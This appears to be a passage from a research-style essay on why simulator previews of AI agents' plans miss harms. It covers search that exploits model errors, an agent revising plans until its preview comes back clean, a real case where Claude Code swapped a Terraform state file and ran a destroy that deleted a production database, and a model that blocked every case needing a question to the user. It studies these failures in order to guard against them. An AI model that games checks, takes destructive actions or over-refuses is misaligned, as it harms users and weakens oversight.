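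When coverage is poor, a warning is stronger evidence than a clean preview. At q = 0.2, a clean preview lowers the risk from 10% to 8.3%, but a warning raises it to 34%. Hahn and colleagues derive a general version of this asymmetry. Starting from even odds, a positive test result is more convincing than a negative one if the test is more likely to be negative when nothing is there than to be positive when something is, provided that the two probabilities add up to more than 1. It can therefore make sense to act on a simulator's warnings while giving little weight to its clean previews.

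A reviewer can't work out q from any of this or from the simulator's output, so someone has to estimate it by other means, such as searching for variables that the simulator lacks. The value will also vary with the plan, because a simulator may cover most of the ways a server restart can go wrong but few of the ways a deletion can.

### More runs and more simulators

Running the preview again is cheap, and a row of clean results looks like stronger evidence than one. Suppose that each run has its own random errors, independent of the others. After n clean runs, the likelihood ratio is

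(1 − q) + q[(1 − d)/(1 − f)]ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. With q = 0.7, a second clean run lowers the risk from 3.6% to 3.2%, and a thousand more would leave it at 3.2%. Even this small improvement requires randomness in the simulator, because a deterministic simulator with fixed inputs produces the same result every time.

Hahn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Oaksford and Hahn found that readers were sensitive to whether an argument cited one study or fifty. That sensitivity is reasonable if the studies could have gone wrong in different ways. But fifty runs of the storage simulator can all miss the same harm, because they all leave out the account in which the audit job runs.

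Using several simulators helps only if they leave out different things. If two simulators with perfect detection and coverage of 0.7 each have the same omissions, clean previews from both leave a risk of 3.2%, the same as a clean preview from one. If their omissions are independent, both lack the route to the harm in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of harmful plans, and the risk falls to 1.0%.

Independence of this kind is hard to get. Two products from different vendors may read the same inventory of servers with the same permissions, and two language models may have learned from much the same text. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety problems in learned simulators, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of "common-mode failure" in systems that share data and internal representations. They also point out that a simulator used to evaluate a system's behaviour is useful as evidence only if it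 is sufficiently independent of that system and covers the conditions in which the system will operate.

For the same reason, a crude second check can lower the risk more than a refined one. Suppose the first simulator has perfect detection and coverage of 0.7. Running a flawless copy of it leaves the risk at 3.2%. If a rough check covers half of the missing routes, detects only 60% of the harms on them, and also predicts no harm, the risk falls to about 2.3%. In the storage example, the company would learn more from a quick look at who has attached each volume over the past year than from a better model of its servers.

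### When the model is likelier to fail than the plan

Some previews report a small probability of harm instead of none, which seems more honest. But the number depends on the model being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

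P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

and the report supplies only P(X | A). In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe would occur if it did. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

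The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in an argument's background theory, its model and its calculations. An omitted variable is usually an error in the model. One of their examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

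The same calculation works for a preview. Suppose a simulator estimates the chance of a harmful deletion at 1 in 100,000. The reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, and a 5% chance of harm if it does. The combined risk is about 1 in 2,000, roughly fifty times the preview's figure. A more precise simulation might lower that figure to 1 in 200,000, but the combined risk would barely change.

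Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about a model can lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it when the reported probability is moderate. When the reported probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt tends to raise the estimate. They add that the correction hardly matters for a reported risk of 10% and isn't worth the trouble when the stakes are small. A reviewer therefore need not make it before an agent deletes a temporary file.

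Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. The unknown risks of deleting a volume don't cancel, because anyone who depends on the volume without the company's knowledge loses it if the plan goes ahead and keeps it if the company waits.

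They propose adding arguments that would fail for different reasons. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that made three such arguments: any black holes the collider produced would rapidly decay; stable ones would be unlikely to lose their charge; and neutral, stable ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still observe. The later arguments matter only if the earlier ones fail.

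### Plans that the simulator helped to choose

The discussion so far has assumed that the simulator only checks a plan produced elsewhere. Many agents instead generate a large number of candidate plans, simulate each one and submit the one with the best predicted result. A preview that predicts no harm is then weaker evidence that the submitted plan is safe, because the simulator influenced which plan the reviewer sees.

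Take 100 candidates, 10 of them harmful, with q = 0.7 and the same error rates as before. On average, 3.2 harmful and 85.5 harmless candidates get clean previews. If the agent picks among these at random, the chosen plan has a 3.6% chance of being harmful. But suppose that each harmful candidate that passed is ten times as likely to rank first as each harmless one. The risk is then

(10 × 3.2) / (10 × 3.2 + 85.5) = 27%

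The chosen plan is now much riskier than a candidate picked at random with no preview. A factor of about three is enough to bring the risk back up to the original 10%.

A moderate advantage can produce a factor of ten. To come first among about 90 candidates, a plan typically needs a score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.6% of ordinary plans score that high. Among plans whose scores are raised by one standard deviation, 6.7% do, about eleven times the share.

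Harmful plans get such a boost when the harm saves money or effort and the simulator does not count it. Suppose the storage agent compares two versions of its clean-up. One deletes all 120 volumes and is predicted to save $1,200 a month. The other keeps the three volumes that the audit job uses and is predicted to save $1,170. Neither preview predicts harm. The simulator does not count preserving the records as a benefit, so an agent that ranks plans by predicted saving will submit the first version.

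Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind about objectives. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine maximises a score that includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the score ends up at its minimum. Until then, the machine can still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an included one, so it has not reached a final state.

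Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below zero. The system's score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four values reach 5 and the total rises to 20. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The score has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but total utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

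The result also applies to agents that score plans by their previews, since a variable missing from the simulator is also missing from the score. But it depends on a trade-off between the omitted variable and what the agent optimises. Storing the audit records costs money, so optimising for savings creates pressure to keep fewer of them. It creates no such pressure on an omitted variable unrelated to cost. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its end, and an agent comparing a hundred plans stops well short of that.

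### Ranking by noisy estimates

Choosing the plan with the highest simulated score is a problem even when the simulator's errors are random and favour no plan. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have a favourable error. In their illustration, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

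The gap grows with the number of options, though slowly. It is about 2.0 standard deviations for 30 options and 2.5 for 100. It shrinks when the options really do differ in value, because the best one then often wins on merit. (In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some incorrect simulation results on this point, but the pattern remained.)

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis. This removes the disappointment about savings but doesn't protect the audit records, because an omission is a bias in one direction rather than a random error. If the agent starts with the same expectation for every plan and the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment doesn't change which plan ranks first.

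### What happens when planners search learned models

Recent research on robot planning has measured this effect directly. The planners search for actions using a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after a series of actions. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples hundreds of action sequences, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats.

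Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the current best plan after every round of such a search. In one task, steering through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. After 30 rounds, the current plan failed on about half of the problems that the search had solved at some point. In all 61 cases where a comparison was possible, the model predicted a better result for the later, failing plan than for the earlier one that worked.

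Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved earlier, while the other six failed at most 8%. Tian and colleagues also tried to identify the failing plans from the model's own predictions, but on the door task the predicted result separated failures from successes only about as well as chance.

Searching longer can still help in some cases. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, the planner never tried a good plan. In the second, it tried one or more bad plans that the model scored at least as well as a known solution. In a task that involved pushing a block, 17 of 20 failures were of the first kind, so a better search could help. On a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld, the failures were of the second kind. The scoring rule was sound there, since it ranked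 a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to what really happened. When applied to the model's predictions, it did so only 54% of the time. Searching longer on those tasks would mostly find plans that the model overrated.

Jia and colleagues also note that an error shared equally by all candidates does not affect which one wins. If every version of the storage clean-up deleted the audit volumes, the omission would hide the harm without affecting the agent's choice. It does affect the choice when some versions delete the volumes and others do not.

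These experiments show that search can find and favour a model's mistakes. They don't show how strongly it favours omitted harms, so they can't confirm the factor of ten. The mistakes they measured were about things the models represented, such as where a block would end up. The researchers could detect those mistakes by checking whether the robot reached its goal, but that check would miss an omitted harm.

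### Limited search and independent checks

There is good evidence that an agent finds few of the simulator's mistakes if it searches only a little. In the recommendation example, the early stages of optimisation helped everyone, and only the later stages did damage. In the door task, stopping at 11 rounds would have been better than continuing to 30. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that samples only actions close to those its original policy would have taken, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model's errors but does not eliminate it. An agent that writes one plan without consulting the simulator, then previews it once, has not selected for the simulator's omissions. The 3.6% figure applies to such a plan, given the same inputs.

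The strength of the search procedure may matter less than one would expect. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a planner that follows gradients exploited errors in the model more than planners that sample. All of them predicted better results than they achieved, by nearly the same margin. This shared optimism was expected because of how the researchers had trained the model's estimates of long-term value. A more powerful optimiser therefore may not always make a preview without predicted harm less trustworthy. However, *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues that the danger can arise with any optimiser, whenever the search concentrates on plans that the model's errors make look better than they are.

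An agent can search by rewriting a single plan after each warning until the preview is clean, so counting the plans submitted for approval can't establish that the search was limited. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans with q = 0.7, the preview correctly warns about roughly 66.5 plans. We now assume that the agent's revisions remove the harm in half of these and move it somewhere the simulator doesn't represent in the other half, while revisions after false alarms change nothing that matters. All 1,000 plans then end up with clean previews, and about 67 of them are harmful. The risk is 6.7%, nearly double what it would be if the agent dropped every plan that produced a warning. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many versions the agent simulated and what it changed after each warning.

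A separate check can undo part of the selection. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the robot's actions from the predicted camera states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%, even though the planner optimised its plans against both the check and the model. But the network learned from the same recordings as the world model and takes that model's predictions as input, so it can expose a plan that doesn't match its own predicted result, but not a harm that neither network represents.

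To catch harms that the simulator omits, the check needs its own source of information. If it catches half of the harmful plans that the simulator passed, and never rejects a harmless one, it lowers the 27% risk in the earlier example to 16%. This assumes that the agent didn't use the check while choosing its plan. If the agent can keep submitting plans until one passes both the simulator and the check, it is searching for harms that both miss.

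## Cases and tests in which a preview left out what mattered

The storage example is invented, but people have acted on real predictions that left out something important. The cases below come from a nuclear test, the certification of an airliner and a website's cloud account. Only the website case involved an AI agent, and the nuclear prediction was a calculated yield rather than a simulated run of a plan. In each case, there was a sign of the omission before the damage occurred. Researchers have also tested language models for similar omissions, under conditions that let them count the omissions.

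### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini in the Pacific. According to *66 years ago*, a short account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield was 15. Brookings puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons, and Ord and colleagues put it at 4 to 8. On any of these figures, the yield was about twice the highest prediction or more.

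The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium, which fuses very readily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected the tritium to come from lithium-6, which made up about 40% of the lithium, and expected the rest, lithium-7, to be essentially inert. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, fusion between tritium and deuterium produces very fast neutrons that can split lithium-7 into tritium and helium. The bomb therefore had much more tritium than the designers had calculated.

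This was a hidden cause in the sense used earlier, since something the model omitted changed a quantity it was predicting. The designers knew how much lithium-7 was in the bomb but left out one of its reactions, so checking the model against a list of the bomb's ingredients would not have revealed the omission.

The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler.

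The word "inert" was a warning sign that someone could have seen before the test. It described more than half of the lithium, and the predicted yield depended on it being correct. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) notes that Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel, so no earlier American test could have shown whether lithium-7 stayed inert inside such a bomb. Recalculating the yield on the assumption that lithium-7 also produced tritium would at least have shown how much the assumption mattered. This is easier to say in hindsight, because a physicist in 1954 had many assumptions to worry about and nothing in the predicted yield pointed to this one.

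### The 737 MAX simulator tests

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. It activated when a sensor indicated that the main wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. During certification, Boeing had to establish how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reviewed that work, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the tests included.

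Boeing put pilots in an engineering flight simulator and moved the simulated stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests concerned how pilots responded to the movement, "regardless of underlying cause". It assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem readily and counter it at once. On this basis it classified unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined the safety requirements that the rest of the design had to meet.

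But a real activation can be caused by a faulty sensor that reports too steep an angle. The same false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and didn't simulate a sensor failure, so its pilots faced none of these warnings. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed didn't mention them either.

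On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker went off during take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic system began to push the nose down. It did this more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew countered each push, though not fully at the end. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, with a difference of about 59 degrees, led to a crash that killed 157 people.

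The NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt either crew to immediately carry out the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quoted Dana Schulze, the agency's director of aviation safety, on the multiple alerts: "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator." The NTSB found that Boeing had based its hazard classification on a simulated event that was easier to recognise than the real one. The agency was writing while the investigations were still under way. It mentioned other factors and did not claim that the alerts missing from the simulation explained the accidents by themselves.

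Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 and had pilots evaluate the hazards again in a motion simulator, but the classification stayed the same. The NTSB's description of the tests suggests that this evaluation also left out the alerts. If so, it could not have exposed the omission.

Engineers could have found the omission by starting from the sensor and listing everything that used its reading. US regulations gave them a reason to look, because they already required alerts to be intelligible to the crew when several occur together. A later sign came on the flight before the Lion Air accident, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same 20-degree disagreement and the stick shaker ran for the entire flight. The captain switched off the electric stabiliser controls, switched them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again. The crew landed safely and reported several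 alerts to an engineer. Their flight was in effect the test missing from the simulator work, and the NTSB found that their response did not match Boeing's assumptions either.

According to Aerospace America, the NTSB recommended tests that consider how all possible flight deck alerts affect the way pilots recognise and respond to a failure. The equivalent for previews of AI plans is to simulate the fault itself and let the simulation produce its effects. For example, if a power cut takes a server offline, a tester who only marks the server as offline will miss the power cut's other effects.

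### The Terraform deletion

Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how an AI agent deleted the systems behind his online courses in February 2026. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to use Terraform to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

Terraform creates and removes cloud resources, such as databases and networks, according to a written configuration. It records the resources it manages in a state file. The "plan" command previews the changes needed to make the recorded resources match the configuration. "Apply" makes those changes, and "destroy" deletes the resources in the state file.

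Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated all of his running infrastructure as nonexistent, which is the closed-world assumption applied to an empty record, so its plan was to build everything from scratch. Grigorev let the agent go from plan to apply without reading the plan, but then noticed a long list of resources being created, which confused him because they already existed. He asked the agent why, learned that Terraform had no record of them, and cancelled the command. By then it had created some duplicates.

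The production database survived this stage, despite the missing file, and was deleted during the clean-up. The agent began deleting the duplicates through AWS's own command-line tool, while Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. It then proposed using "destroy" instead, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.

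Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. But the restored file listed the production systems, which Terraform had also created. The command deleted the whole course platform, including the private network, the load balancers and the database, where one table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. The database's automated snapshots disappeared too. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours later.

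The first preview was wrong because the record it used was nearly empty. The second record contained the production systems, but nobody previewed the deletion. A dry run of "destroy" at that point would presumably have listed the production database, giving Grigorev a warning. So a preview can go out of date when the record it uses changes, even if everyone still thinks of the plan as "remove the duplicates". The loss of the snapshots, which Grigorev writes he hadn't expected, was an indirect effect of deleting the database, so even an up-to-date preview might not have made it obvious.

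There were several warning signs. The clearest was the long list of new resources. Grigorev acted on it, but he treated it as a problem with the duplicates and not as a reason to distrust whatever record Terraform used next. The agent also changed its method, from deleting resources it had identified one by one to proposing to delete everything listed in a file. At the outset, it had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests.

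Unlike the other two cases, this one rests almost entirely on the account of one person involved, Grigorev. He had little reason to flatter himself, though, and he blames his own reliance on the agent.

### Plausible predictions that omit the deciding fact

A language model can make accurate predictions and still leave out what a reviewer needs. Wang and colleagues distinguish between information that is sufficient for a task and information that is sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. Some models learn to predict only what helps them plan, such as rewards and values. In the storage example, deleting a volume saves $10 a month whether the volume is unused or the audit job attaches it every quarter, so a simulator trained only to predict savings would not learn to tell the two cases apart.

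The format of the prediction matters too. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of formats for simulating web pages, in which plain-language summaries of what changed were competitive with the page's full code for scoring actions a few steps ahead. But the summaries, which are the easiest format for a reviewer to read, got worse fastest as the plans grew longer.

Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, test for the deciding fact directly. Their benchmark, SafeWebWorld, gives a language model a user's goal, a security policy, a description of a web page and a proposed action. The model has to predict what the action would do, state the relevant security evidence and choose one of three decisions:

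- Execute, if the policy permits the action as it stands.
- Ask, if someone first has to settle who authorised the action, what it covers or what the user intended.
- Block, if the policy prohibits the action.

The main test set has 3,000 cases. The right decision is to execute in 600, ask in 409 and block in 1,991. The dangers include hidden instructions on web pages, unauthorised payments, malicious downloads, phishing and leaks of private data.

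In one example, an agent is about to install a software update from an unverified source, and a model predicts that the update will install successfully. The prediction is probably true, but it doesn't mention that the source is unverified, which is the reason to block the installation. Hu and colleagues call this a false-safe future, meaning a plausible prediction that supports going ahead because it omits the fact that should have stopped the action.

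A human annotator, with AI assistance, judged the plausibility of 3,000 predictions that ten open models made on the same 300 cases. A second annotator checked 150 of the predictions. They judged 86.1% to be plausible consequences of the action. Hu and colleagues also report that 80.4% of the plausible predictions came from cases in which the right decision was to ask or block, but 80% of the 300 cases were of this kind. Their counts imply that 86.5% of predictions were plausible in cases where the agent should not have gone ahead, compared with 84.5% in cases where it could. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.02, so knowing that a prediction is plausible gives a reviewer almost no help in deciding whether to allow the action.

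The ten models differed widely in their decisions. The table shows five of the models. The plausibility figures come from the 300 cases that the annotators used, and the other figures come from all 3,000.

| Model | Predictions judged plausible | Unsafe cases wrongly executed | "Ask" cases recognised | "Block" cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 0.0% | 78.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 0.8% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
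| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 0.08% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| WebWorld-8B | 77.7% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 91.5% |
| WebWorld-32B | 84.3% | 5.2% | 40.6% | 82.5% |

WebSynthesis wrongly allowed only two of the 2,400 unsafe actions, but it recognised none of the 409 cases that called for a question to the user. The published error rates imply that it blocked all 409. A company using it would rarely see a dangerous action go through, but would never learn that a quick question could have settled the matter. This kind of error can do harm in practice, because people tend to switch off a tool that refuses too much or approve its refusals without looking.

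The WebWorld models, which their developers trained specifically to simulate web pages, did no better overall than general-purpose models. All three produced less plausible predictions than the general-purpose Qwen3 models of the same size. They reproduced somewhat more of the security evidence but allowed more unsafe actions.

Hu and colleagues also tested three commercial models on the smaller set, which contained 240 unsafe cases. GPT-5.6 wrongly allowed 27 of these, Claude Opus 4.8 allowed 31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed 10. GPT-5.6 and Gemini each recognised six of the 41 cases that called for a question, and Claude recognised two. The researchers caution against ranking the models on these figures because each ran through its own provider's interface with different settings.

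### Deciding from the preview alone

One SafeWebWorld experiment approximates the situation of a reviewer who reads only the preview. Hu and colleagues gave two models the original information, only the model's earlier prediction, or both. They measured the average share of execute, ask and block cases that each model got right.

| Model | Original information | Prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
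| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 61.0% | 67.1% |

Llama allowed none of the 2,400 unsafe actions when it had the original information, but allowed 384 when it had only the prediction. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prediction-only version withheld the security policy as well as the facts about the page, so omissions in the predictions don't explain the whole difference.

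When Llama was given a prediction on top of all its original information, it recognised only 26% of the cases that called for a question, down from 76%. Qwen hardly changed, so the effect doesn't hold for every model. But Llama's result shows that adding a preview can distract a decision-maker from information it already had, and people who design approval screens should test for this before assuming that more information helps.

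Having the model write out the missing evidence did not solve the problem by itself. After extra training, Llama's written evidence contained 88% of the words in the reference evidence, up from 23%. This measure counts matching words, so a good paraphrase can score badly. Over the same training, Llama's recognition of "ask" cases fell from 74% to 0.5%, mostly at a stage before the final one. It now wrote down the relevant fact but blocked the action instead of asking. Qwen3-8B, given similar training, improved on both measures.

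Much of the lost ability was still present in the probabilities that the trained models assigned to the three decisions. Hu and colleagues raised average accuracy to 96% by fitting a simple formula to these probabilities from Llama and Qwen together. They then tested the formula on 30 sets of three matched cases, where the right decisions were to execute, ask and block. It got all three right in only 9% of the sets, against 73% for the original Llama model. The high overall score may therefore come in good part from recognising familiar types of scenario. A reviewer should be wary of a safety score that nobody has checked on pairs of plans that differ only in who authorised them.

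SafeWebWorld tests a milder kind of omission than the one in the storage example. The storage simulator had no information about the audit job, whereas SafeWebWorld's models could find the deciding fact in the policy or the page description. The benchmark tested whether their predictions and decisions took that fact into account. The annotators didn't record which individual predictions omitted a deciding fact, so the 86.1% can't be turned into a rate of false-safe futures. More than half of the test cases are synthetic, and the researchers present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not as an estimate of how often such failures occur in use.

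Requiring a system to ask the user questions can help when it knows what information is missing. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues present in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), checks commands to robots. A language model lists possible hazards and unknown facts, and fixed rules then decide whether to authorise the command, refuse it or ask the user. SafeGate asks when a critical fact is unknown, or when the model names a hazard for which there are no written safety conditions. The researchers developed it partly because older checks catch only what an engineer thought to check for. But the last rule authorises every command that triggers none of the others. SafeGate therefore still makes the closed-world assumption, treating a hazard as absent if the model lists neither the hazard nor an unknown fact that points to it.

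### Agents that could use an exact simulator

In all of these failures, the prediction was missing something. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents a complete simulator, an exact copy of their environment where they could try out actions before acting in the real one. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. A wrong move can be impossible to undo, especially in the box puzzle.

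The researchers tested nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that can process both images and text. They ran the agents in three conditions: without knowledge of the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to simulate each action first. The simulator always gave correct answers, so one would expect the agents with access to it to do better.

Most of the models did slightly worse when the simulator was optional. Only the GPT-5 models avoided an average decline. Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and within the GPT family, larger models used it less often than smaller ones. Agents misused its predictions about 15% of the time, for instance by trying only one possible future or by preferring their own reasoning to the simulation's results. Requiring simulation did not reliably help, and performance fell by as much as 5% in some settings.

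Qian and colleagues also tried questions about images, where a video-generating model supplied the predictions. Access to this model made almost no difference to the answers. That result is less informative because the generated images could be wrong.

The study appeared in January 2026 and used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may well handle a simulator better. It measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they avoided harm. Given its results, though, even a company that fixed every omission in its simulator would have to check separately that its agents and reviewers act on what the previews show.

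### The missing base rate

None of this evidence shows how often real previews omit a harm, which is the figure a reviewer would most like to have. Castle Bravo, the 737 MAX and the Terraform deletion are known because they went badly. Nobody has counted the predictions that omitted just as much but led to no damage, or to damage that no one traced back to them. SafeWebWorld's designers chose its proportion of unsafe actions, and the simulator in the foresight experiment could not omit anything that happened in its environment.

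Measuring the rate would require a sample of ordinary plans that people approved after a clean preview, and a record of every harm that followed, including harms to things the simulator did not store. The record would be harder to get than the sample. In the storage example, an investigator would have to wait three months and then ask the auditors, who have no connection to the clean-up and may never have heard of it. Until someone does this work, reviewers have no measured rate to start from when estimating a simulator's coverage.

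## Finding omitted variables and putting them into the preview

Without a measured rate of omissions, a reviewer has to look for omissions in each plan. The reviewer can read the preview and ask what is missing, but a well-known experiment suggests that people do this badly, even when they know the subject.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those into their own causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when such a diagram lacks major branches. Their full tree for a car that fails to start had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems".

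The researchers showed the full tree to 93 students. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading. The researchers warned them that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, along with those of professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

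| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students saw a tree that was missing branches worth 39 percentage points, but they added only 6 points to "all other problems", about a sixth of what they should have. They gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Mechanics who saw the same tree moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh given these numbers, although the groups were small. The mechanics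 still failed to account for more than half of the missing share, even though the tree covered their own trade.

A second study replicated the result and found another that is more directly relevant to previews. People who saw a pruned tree, with some causes left out, gave lower estimates of the total risk of starting failures from all causes than people who saw the full tree.

Later work has mostly asked why this happens. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, by Russo and Kolzow (1994), tested three explanations, roughly that unlisted causes don't come to mind (availability), that people are unsure which heading a cause belongs under (ambiguity), and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Such trust would be partly reasonable, since a competent source usually does include the main causes. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*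 reports that people with more knowledge of the domain were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

People could estimate these shares without naming any missing branch, so the estimates don't directly measure how well a reviewer would search. They do suggest that a reviewer who reads the preview first will tend to see it as more complete than it is. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) similarly argues that safety engineers who start from an AI-generated hazard analysis adopt its categories, spend most of their time checking what it lists, and doubt themselves when they think of something it lacks. Siddique puts checking at 60 to 70% of their effort, but this is his own estimate in a mainly theoretical paper. His remedy is for people and AI to search separately and for a lead analyst to merge the lists afterwards, which takes little enough effort to be worth adopting anyway.

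### Starting from the plan

The search should therefore begin with the plan's actions, and preferably with someone who hasn't seen the preview. For each action, this person lists what it reads, what it writes, what it uses up and whom or what it notifies. Deleting a volume in the storage example gives the following:

- Reads: the volume's identifier, and whether a server has it attached now.
- Writes: the list of volumes, the monthly bill and the contents of the disk, which it erases.
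- Uses up: the chance to recover the data, unless someone has a copy.
- Notifies: the provider's activity log, and any program set to react to deletions.

Comparing this with the simulator's state variables shows that none of them represents the disk's contents, and the comparison doesn't require knowing about the audit job.

The next step is to find out who or what depends on each thing the plan changes. Useful sources include attachment logs, access permissions, scheduled jobs, configuration files and the people whose names are on the account. The attachment log has to cover at least one full cycle of the least frequent user. Thirty days of attachments would probably miss a quarterly audit, and a year would catch it but could miss records that the company keeps for a legal claim. Each dependant may have dependants of its own. For example, the audit job reads the volumes, the auditors rely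 on the job, and the company may need the audit to keep offering one of its services. The search can stop following a chain when it reaches something the simulator already represents or a harm that the reviewer would want to know about.

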